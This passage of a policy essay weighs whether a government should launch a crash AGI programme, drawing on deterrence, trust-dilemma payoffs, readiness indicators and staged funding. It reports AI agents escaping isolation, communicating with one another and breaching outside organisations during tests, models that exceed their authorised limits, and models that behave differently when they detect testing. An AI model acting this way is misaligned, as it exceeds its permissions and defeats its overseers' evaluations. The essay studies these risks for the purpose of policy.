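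Their conclusion requires a rival that is willing to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would be willing. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual and harder to recognise than a nuclear launch, so a rival might not know when to act. Its leaders might not believe the technology was decisive. They would also have to fear the response, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear strike. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

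Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage happens before the threat matures, so it doesn't need the guaranteed retaliation that nuclear deterrence needs. They propose fully automated AI research as the line a rival should not cross, and expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough to intervene. They also think vague lines can work. No country has tried to shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly what response that would bring.

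This answer is good on red lines but weaker on escalation. A state afraid to bomb a data centre may still be willing to interfere quietly with a training run, especially since runs often go wrong anyway. Covert sabotage therefore seems much more likely than open attack, though it is less certain to stop the project.

Sabotage might only need to delay the programme. Pooling the leading laboratories' computing would gain about a year, so a year's delay would cancel the gain. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, but a very large one takes two or three years to build.

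Private laboratories face some of the same danger. A company that fully automated its research would cross the line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, even if no government project existed. A national programme would also have a declared aim, which would make the threat easier to believe, and probably a single site, which would be easier to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to deter anyone. A government that announced a programme to build AGI without defining it more precisely would leave rivals to guess how much they had to fear.

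### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to defeat the case for a race using its own assumptions. They take two from its supporters, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They then draw three consequences:

- **War:** a rival that understands what is coming has a strong reason to attack the project, or to steal its results.
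- **Loss of control:** the advantage is decisive only if the system's abilities rise extremely fast, which is also when its developers have least time to learn to control it.
- **Power at home:** people who control a system that can overwhelm foreign armies could also overwhelm their own country's institutions.

States should therefore prefer a world in which nobody races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the difference with invented payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when:

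10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9

On these payoffs, a government would need to be only about 11% sure that its rival would show restraint, so an inspection system could keep the peace even if it were far from perfect.

But the result depends heavily on what a state expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, the state must be at least 50% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it is worth 10 or more, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers keep the value low, but a leader who expects to control the system, avoid a war and shape the next century will think it is high.

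They give their own example in which racing is rational. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building it, which it considers equally bad, so it races. Adding an independent 15% risk of a ruinous war would raise the danger of racing to 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24%, and reverse the choice. So the assumptions behind a race don't by themselves refute it, but they do mean that its supporters must count all three dangers, which Aschenbrenner's case for speed doesn't do systematically.

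The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Katzke and Futerman accept that AGI might spread gradually through the economy without giving any state a decisive advantage. Much of their criticism would not apply to a programme that pursued AGI to speed up science or economic growth, provided that rivals believed it would not go beyond those aims.

It is also disputed whether an AI race is under way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and find that China doesn't talk or behave in public as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a country in a race would be unlikely to do. They worry that American talk of a race could start one.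 A government that cites competition with China to justify launching a programme should have better evidence than the American debate has offered so far.

### Whether safety research is ready too

A programme that built AGI but could not control it would be worse than one that failed to build it. Levin and Maas's six criteria also apply to alignment research.

| Criterion | Making AI more capable | Making AI reliable |
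|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Several lists, in dispute | Known faults, but no agreement that fixing them is enough |
| Production function | Training loss predictable, abilities less so | No comparable curve for how safely a stronger model will behave |
| Capital intensiveness | Computing buys a good deal of progress | Largely untested at great scale |
| Parallelism | Many experiments at once | Many experiments at once |
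| Feedback speed | Fast where a computer can score the result | Fast for faults in present models, poor for those of stronger ones |
| Behaviour of key actors | Heavy spending | Pauses when safeguards fell short |

Feedback is the most serious weakness. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a model's behaviour without revealing the reasons for it, so a model may behave well in training and differently in use. Leading models can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A good result may therefore show only that the model recognised the test. Hendrycks and colleagues add that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages of automated AI research at full scale. The MAUD Committee faced a similar problem in 1941 because it could not test a small version of the bomb, but failure was less dangerous in that case because a failed bomb would only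 have fizzled.

Experts disagree about how dangerous a failure of alignment would be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none. This uncertainty is a problem for a government that has to set a limit on the risk. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. AI researchers have no comparable calculation, so a government could adopt Compton's limit and still not know whether it had met it.

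Events in 2026 bear on the last row of the table. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

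The pauses are better evidence than the companies' statements about safety, because pausing is expensive. They suggest that the people who know these systems best thought their safeguards had fallen behind. They also show that a developer can notice a problem and stop. That might be harder for a national programme, particularly if its leaders believed a rival was close behind. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than come second.

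Aschenbrenner thinks a project well ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead to work on safety. That would work only if rivals had not stolen the model and the project's leaders were willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leaders would be willing, since they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

Some people would prefer a crash programme for safety itself. In the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, Chris van Merwijk (2022) imagined that leading scientists would realise late that some laboratory would soon build AGI, and that a great effort to align it would follow within months or years. He did not argue that this was likely or desirable. Samuel Hammond called for such a project in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). The forum proposal *Funding the AI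 alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* would give hundreds or thousands of researchers as much computing power as the leading companies have.

Van Merwijk's scenario has the same weakness as a bomb project in 1932, because the money might arrive before researchers knew how to use it. That is a reason to fund the basic work early. AI agents could do some of it, but Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were much better at engineering than at dropping a bad idea, and a bad idea about safety may look fine until a stronger model exposes it. The proposed institute would also hire researchers away from work on more capable AI, so it could gain time even if alignment was not ready for a large programme.

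### Theft, lawful authority and control

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and warns that securing a national project would not be easy either. Outsiders cannot easily verify the claim about penetration, but Hendrycks and Khoja also consider security at most laboratories remarkably lax. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

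A government could make AI research more secure, but the restrictions would have drawbacks. Aschenbrenner proposes that researchers work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Katzke and Futerman expect such rules to drive away talented people, and point out that Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

They also identify a dilemma that better security can't solve. If spies can copy the model, the rival keeps pace and the programme gains little, but if they can't, the rival is about to fall permanently behind and has more reason to attack. Theft may even ease tensions, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. A government that wanted to secure its project and keep the peace would probably have to reassure its rivals in some other way.

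A national programme also needs lawful authority. It is contested whether the president could centralise AI development under existing law. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved because the project would cost trillions of dollars, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials.

Legal approval would not settle who controlled the result. Aschenbrenner, like Katzke and Futerman, thinks that whoever commanded a superintelligence could overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner concludes that a democratic state should hold it, because courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American armed forces. He thinks the radical proposal is to trust a few company heads with military power. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government project would give the same power to a handful of officials working quickly and in secret.

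The best argument against Aschenbrenner on this point is in a footnote to his own essay, where he observes that a company head could carry out a coup without his employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. A president or a general could do the same. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system will do so only if its developers have trained it to. Katzke and Futerman therefore want any such system to follow constitutional principles that its operators can't override. This depends on alignment, because researchers who can't reliably make a model follow its instructions can't reliably make it refuse unlawful ones either.

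Keeping several projects is another safeguard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues tentatively against merging them, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. Several laboratories can expose one another's abuses, and none has a monopoly on the strongest model. However, they also give thieves more targets and may cut corners to stay ahead of one another. A merger would end that domestic rivalry, but it might alarm China enough to make international rivalry worse. One project has real advantages if the main fear is careless competition between American companies, but several projects under common security rules look safer if the main fear is a seizure of power.

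### National or international

Aschenbrenner proposes bringing in allies through something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute DeepMind's researchers, while Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip industry. The coalition would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Allies could provide some of the checks that a purely American project would lack. But China would remain outside the coalition and have much the same reason to sabotage it.

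A "CERN for AI" could include rival countries. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets its member states share machines that few of them could afford alone. Some proposals are for a joint research centre, while the Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023, would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. If every major power belonged to the project and received its results, none would need to fear that another would use those results to dominate it.

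The comparison makes the idea look more feasible than it is, because CERN does no military work and publishes its results. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project. Members would also have to agree on who could stop a training run, and each additional member would add another route for theft. Joint safety research is more modest and could go ahead even if the rest failed. Rendall and colleagues favour it because it would improve the odds that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to align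 it.

States could also agree not to build superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt implausible, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

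The disagreement is largely about inspection. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets too. They think superintelligence would be easier to inspect without revealing such secrets, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a state could keep separate from its military computing. This argument holds only while training needs data centres of that size. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually allow superintelligence to be built on ordinary hardware, and an agreement based on counting data centres would then stop working.

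### What a government could check first

| Condition | A check before launch | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic need | Have independent analysts compare a programme with security aid and regulation for private laboratories | Whether superintelligence would decide a war |
| Rivals' response | Ask rival governments what they would treat as a threat, and rehearse the crisis in war games | Whether they would act as they say |
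| Safety | Let outside evaluators test the newest models, and write down in advance which results would stop the work | How a stronger model would behave |
| Theft | Order an intelligence agency to try to steal a dummy model | Whether a trusted insider would later change sides |
| Lawful authority | Pass a law that sets the budget, the leadership and the right to stop the project | Whether officials would obey it in a crisis |
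| International control | Let inspectors from both sides examine one data centre | Whether either side had hidden another |

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war, but players who risk nothing may attack more readily than real leaders would.

The law is the easiest condition to verify, because anyone can read it. The hardest is how a stronger model will behave, which no check before launch can establish. A programme could manage that uncertainty only by testing each model before training the next and being willing to stop. The theft trial and the inspection could begin immediately and would be useful even if no programme followed, because private laboratories already hold models worth stealing.

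## From indicators to a decision to launch, wait or proceed in stages

A government that had met all those conditions would still have to judge whether the field was ready, using indicators that are sometimes wrong. Simple arithmetic can stop it from treating one good result as proof or counting the same evidence twice.

### How far one indicator should move a belief

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the field is ready. An indicator, such as a laboratory's correct forecast of what a large training run will achieve, appears in 80% of ready fields and 30% of unready ones. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

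Suppose that 20 of 100 fields in this position are ready, and that the indicator appears in 16 of those 20 and in 24 of the 80 unready fields. Of the 40 fields that show the indicator, 16 are ready, so an official who sees it should raise the estimated chance that a field is ready from 20% to 40%. A launch would still probably be premature. If the indicator is absent, the estimate should fall to about 7%.

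A second indicator with the same error rates raises the estimate from 40% to 64% if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it only repeats the first, as when a ministry's report repeats the laboratory's forecast, the estimate stays at 40%. Most pairs of indicators fall between these cases. If the second indicator copies the first in half of cases and is independent in the rest, the estimate rises only to 48%.

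Repeated checking also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose officials check a fresh indicator of this quality every year and launch at the first positive signal. If the field remains unready throughout, they have an 83% chance of a false alarm within five years. They should also count the years without a signal as evidence.

The error rates are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has a hundred comparable fields to measure them on. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on automated AI research that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some participants expected rapid progress and others expected a plateau, and each side could explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau could attribute it to a lack of general intelligence,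 while those expecting rapid progress could attribute it to a fault in the surrounding software that developers would soon fix.

In effect, the two sides disagreed about the 80% and the 30%, so more data might not have led them to agree. Before a result is known, an official could ask each side how likely that result would be if the field were ready, and how likely if it were not. A side that gives the same probability in both cases thinks the result is irrelevant to readiness, and shouldn't cite it later as evidence.

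### The cost of each mistake

Whether 40% or 64% is enough depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let p be the chance that the field is ready, W the cost of a premature launch and L the cost of failing to launch when the field is ready. Launching is the better choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + L)

| Cost of missing the moment, compared with a premature launch | Launch if the chance of readiness exceeds | Decision at 40% | Decision at 64% |
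|---|---|---|---|
| One third as much | 75% | Wait | Wait |
| The same | 50% | Wait | Launch |
| Three times as much | 25% | Launch | Launch |

A premature programme on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost about $366 billion over three years and take chips from other users, and it might start a race. How much a government loses by missing the right time to launch depends mainly on who would reach the goal instead. It loses little if domestic companies would get there a year later under acceptable safeguards, but it could lose a great deal if a hostile state would get there first. Two officials who agree on the evidence can therefore reasonably disagree about launching.

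Very large estimates of L deserve suspicion. If missing the moment does 99 times as much harm as launching too early, a 1% chance of readiness is enough to justify a launch, and the same reasoning would have supported a crash programme in 1983. Anyone who argues this way needs good evidence for such a large estimate.

Officials can also pay for another test before they decide. Suppose launching too early and wrongly staying out would each cost 100 units, and the chance of readiness is 40%. The expected cost is 60 units for launching now and 40 for staying out. If officials run a second, independent test and launch only if the field passes, they have an 18% chance of launching too early and an 8% chance of wrongly staying out. The expected cost falls from 40 to 26, so the test is worth up to 14 units.

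But testing takes time. A test that costs 5 units is worthwhile only if a successful programme would lose less than about 28 units from the delay. A year-long test could cancel out everything a programme gained by pooling computing. Officials need tests that are quick or that can run while slower preparations continue.

### Formal readiness reviews

Governments already have a standard scale, technology readiness levels, for judging whether a technology is mature enough for a large commitment. A NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974, and the modern one has nine levels. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles, level 3 that they have a proof of concept, level 6 that a pilot-scale prototype works in a relevant environment, and level 9 that the complete system is in operation.

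The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains how to use the scale. An independent team lists a project's critical technologies, which are those the system needs in order to work and that are either new or used in a new way. The team rates each one using test evidence and reports its findings before the next "stage gate", when officials decide whether to commit more money. Technologies should reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before product development begins. If one falls short, managers can choose a more mature alternative, relax the requirements or keep working on it.

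GAO supports this rule with a comparison of four products. The Comanche helicopter began with its new technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost doubled and its schedule slipped by 120%. An anti-armour weapon that started at levels 2 and 3 cost 88% more than planned. A satellite and a car whose new technologies started at levels 6 and 8 had no overruns. Four products are too few to prove much, and GAO acknowledges that the Comanche had other problems, including changes to its funding and scope. The US Army's Future Combat Systems is a larger example. By the middle of its development schedule, it had spent $12 billion, and 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. It was cancelled in 2011.

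The rule would also have stopped the Manhattan Project, which skipped the pilot plants that would have brought its methods to level 6. GAO's threshold suits purchases that can be delayed, and the wartime government didn't think it could delay the bomb.

Several groups have adapted the levels to AI. Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, borrowed from spacecraft engineering because they thought machine learning projects were often rushed. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) rates a system at the level of its least mature part. *RAIL* (2026) describes this framework as having ten levels, with "switchbacks" that let a project return to an earlier level.

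*RAIL* also explains that the original scale suits AI badly because NASA designed it for hardware and software that behave predictably, while an AI model that works in the laboratory may perform worse on unfamiliar data. A newer framework for military AI therefore adds minimum standards for alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness.

The least-mature-part rule helps guard against too much enthusiasm. If a model's language skills are at level 9 and its ability to keep learning is at level 2, the whole system is at level 2. But reviewers can rate only the parts they know about. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, the missing part has no rating and can't lower the overall rating.

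According to GAO, reviewers need to know what the system is and where it will operate before they can rate a technology above the lowest levels. Nobody knows this about AGI, so a high rating for a present-day model would apply to some narrower use. GAO's experts also think a rating stays valid for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes, so a review of leading AI models might be out of date before Congress had voted on funding.

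The levels also show how mature a technology is, but readiness for a national programme depends on how much faster it would advance with more money. At level 9 the system already works, so a programme to build it would be too late. GAO mentions a supplementary method, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, which comes closer because it estimates what work would raise a technology to the next level, how much time and money that would take, and how likely the work is to fail. Officials could use it for known problems such as continual learning, and keep the nine levels for chips, power supplies and training software. For the programme as a whole, the MAUD report is a better model, because it gave a quantity, a cost and a date, and identified the largest gap in its own case.

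### Committing in stages

Officials rarely have to choose between doing nothing and spending $122 billion a year. They can start small and tie each increase to a test. One possible plan, with illustrative sums, would be:

| Stage | Commitment | Result that justifies the next stage | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bets | $1 billion a year for several approaches to missing abilities | One approach passes an outside test that current models fail | None passes within three years |
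| Trial at larger scale | Several billion dollars to run the best approach with ten times the computing | Ability improves as much as a sealed forecast predicted | Prediction error falls, but useful ability doesn't improve |
| Full programme | Up to 0.4% of GDP, renewed each year | Each year's milestone | Two missed milestones, or a company reaches the goal first |

The small bets should rest on different assumptions, because one shared mistake could make them all fail. GAO notes that agencies often develop rival technologies side by side in the early stages, when the candidates are about equally mature and nobody has the data to choose between them.

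Some preparations should start before the tests are complete. Permits and plans for power stations cost little but take a long time, so a government could start on them during the first stage. Chips are expensive, but they arrive within months and improve quickly. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, as Berg and Ho assume, waiting a year cuts the price of a given amount of computing by 23%. A government that prepares sites early and buys chips late would lose less money if it stopped the programme, and would lose little time if it went ahead.

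Stopping a programme is likely to be harder than starting one. GAO describes optimism as pervasive in large acquisitions. Managers may accept an immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding, and contractors may exaggerate before they sign. A law could make stopping the default by ending funding unless examiners outside the programme confirm that it has passed a test. Legislators should choose the test, the deadline and the examiners before the first payment, because a manager who can choose the test later will usually find one that the programme passes.

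The last stopping rule in the table guards against a late launch. If a private laboratory reaches the goal first, the programme should end or adopt a new goal.

Staging delays the programme if the field is ready, because every gate takes time. If the field is not ready, the government loses very little, because it will have spent a few billion dollars on basic research, some of which might help somebody make the final discovery.

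### What to monitor, and how people could game it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI does AI research and what follows from that. They include computing's share of research spending, the way researchers divide their time, and the decisions that AI systems may take without approval. They recommend using the measures together, because each has different faults. Some of their measures also fit Levin and Maas's criteria:

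| Criterion | Indicator | Source | Who could collect it | What would change the judgement | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Listed problems solved for each new one discovered | Public register and unseen tests | Independent expert panel | A system passes the test for continual learning, or a major unlisted problem appears | Split easy problems into many, or redefine hard ones |
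| Production function | Accuracy of sealed forecasts for much larger training runs | Laboratories' training results | Outside evaluators | About nine in ten results fall within narrow ranges | Forecast wide ranges, or train on the test material |
| Capital intensiveness | Progress by teams that receive extra computing but no extra staff | Randomised trials and company accounts | Government agency, in confidence | Extra computing alone brings large gains | Count customers' computing as research |
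| Parallelism | Progress when more teams join one problem | Trials and surveys of research managers | Research funders | Twice the teams make nearly twice the progress | Present near-copies as separate approaches |
| Feedback speed | Time from an idea to a result that others trust | Experiment logs | Evaluators inside companies | Long tests shrink from months to days | Drop the slow tests, or use unrealistic simulations |
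| Behaviour of key actors | Unexplained changes in publishing, hiring and use of chips | Company reports, trade data and intelligence | Government analysts | Several changes at once, with no product to explain them | Announce projects that never go ahead, or hide real ones |

Several of these tricks don't require an outright lie. Chan and colleagues warn that test questions taken from public sources can end up in training data, which inflates scores. Companies may also publish only their strong results. A company that can pick its best result from five has the same advantage as an official who waits five years for one good signal. Models that detect that they are being tested can also distort the evidence.

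A laboratory may overstate the field's readiness if it wants a government contract, or understate it if it fears nationalisation. The monitors should therefore choose which experiments to examine, and a separate body should decide on the launch, so that nobody's budget depends on how they read the indicators.

Toner and colleagues point out that tests of ability can give early warning, because AI systems can do a task before companies rely on them for it. Figures on spending and staff reflect real use but arrive later. A company might keep its researchers on the payroll long after AI had taken over most of their work, so a stable headcount would be poor evidence that nothing had changed.

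### The Institute for Progress's plan

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. The following month the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded with 23 proposals, several of which would give the government more information about that research.

It wants companies to disclose five kinds of information:

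- general AI capabilities, and how resources translate into progress
- AI's performance on research tasks
- each company's use of AI in its own research, including how often people review the work
- risk management and incidents
- the written rules that describe how a model should behave

Officials judging readiness would learn most from the first three, which would help them estimate the production function and see how far computing can replace researchers. Yet the Institute for Progress would leave those three to voluntary disclosure, and wants legal requirements mainly for information about risk. This is a serious gap for a launch decision, since Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share selectively to attract investment.

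A legal requirement could backfire, however. Some former officials at the workshop thought that companies already shared information quite freely in private, and that strict rules might give their lawyers more control over what they shared. Toner and colleagues suggest, as one option, detailed reports for the government and general ones for the public.

The Institute for Progress also proposes placing government staff inside the companies. They would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and could ask about failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. CAISI would have at least $84 million a year and direct access to a senior official. That $84 million is less than 0.1% of one year's spending on a Manhattan-sized programme, so it would be worth paying even if it improved the decision only slightly.

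Another proposal is for CAISI to write "if-then" guidelines, which would set out in advance what should happen when AI research crosses a threshold. The Institute wants a breach to prompt consideration of moving people and computing away from the riskiest research and towards safety, public resilience and wider use of existing AI. A government could write its rules for a national programme in the same form.

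The two sets of rules could conflict. If AI systems began to do most AI research, advocates of a programme might think the field was ready for enormous investment, while the Institute might see a reason to slow that research down. A government should decide which response it wants before this happens, while companies and officials have less at stake.

### When rivals reach the same conclusion

A judgement that the field is ready can change what other states do. Levin and Maas think that governments find it fairly easy to cooperate on AI while AGI seems distant, because a state that stops cooperating gains little in the short term. During this period, each state keeps concluding that no amount of money would let it sprint to AGI. A few theoretical advances could change that conclusion quite suddenly. Two states would then face a prisoner's dilemma, and both might sprint although both would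 be better off if neither did. This could happen even if neither had wanted AGI for military purposes.

Invented payoffs show how the danger grows with the evidence. Each number is the result for one government:

| Situation and choice | Rival waits | Rival sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Field ready, government waits | 0 | −10 |
| Field ready, government sprints | 2 | −3 |
| Field unready, government waits | 0 | 0 |
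| Field unready, government sprints | −3 | −3 |

With the original 20% chance of readiness, waiting is better even if the rival sprints. At 40%, after one signal, the choice depends on whether the government trusts its rival to wait. Sprinting is better only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to sprint. At 64%, after two independent signals, sprinting is better whatever the rival does, and the government and its rival are in a prisoner's dilemma.

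Two governments that both think the field is probably unready could still launch because each suspects the other might. The result also depends on the small prize for sprinting alone. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, sprinting alone is worse than waiting, so a government certain that the field was ready could still hold back.

Staged commitment can add to the suspicion. A rival that sees new power stations and large sites may think a sprint has begun, whatever the official plan is. A government could reduce this risk by publishing a limit on the computing power for each stage and allowing inspectors to check it. In a related proposal, the Institute for Progress suggests that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them.

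### Open or secret monitoring

Levin and Maas favour shared, public measures of how close the runway is, which they think could work as a fire alarm and give others time to take precautions. They fear that an authoritarian state might sprint in secret while democracies ignored the signs. Public measures would help democratic governments judge how likely that was and work together against it. Levin and Maas recognise that publishing such a guide could be hazardous, but prefer open discussion to "state actors groping privately for answers amidst high uncertainty".

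The main objection to public warnings is that every government receives them at the same time. In the example above, two published signals would raise both governments' estimates from 20% to 64% and start the race that the monitoring was meant to prevent. A detailed public list of solved and unsolved problems would also show a lagging state where to spend its money.

Secret indicators have a similar problem. If two states rely on separate secret indicators, each with a 30% chance of a false alarm, there is a 51% chance that at least one state gets a false alarm, compared with 30% if they share one indicator. A shared false alarm misleads both states, but outside experts can examine it and point out the error. If a secret false alarm prompts one state to launch a programme, its rival may see the launch and follow without learning of the error.

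Levin and Maas have the better case for publishing the criteria, the methods and the industry-wide results. Their case is weaker for the details of a particular breakthrough, which could help a rival catch up. Governments could keep those details confidential and still publish an overall judgement.

Readiness reports would have to be published on a fixed schedule, whatever their findings. Otherwise, a government might be tempted to release them while the field was judged unready and withhold the first one with a different finding. Analysts abroad would notice the missing report, much as Flyorov noticed the missing papers on uranium, and would probably infer, as he did, that secret work had begun.
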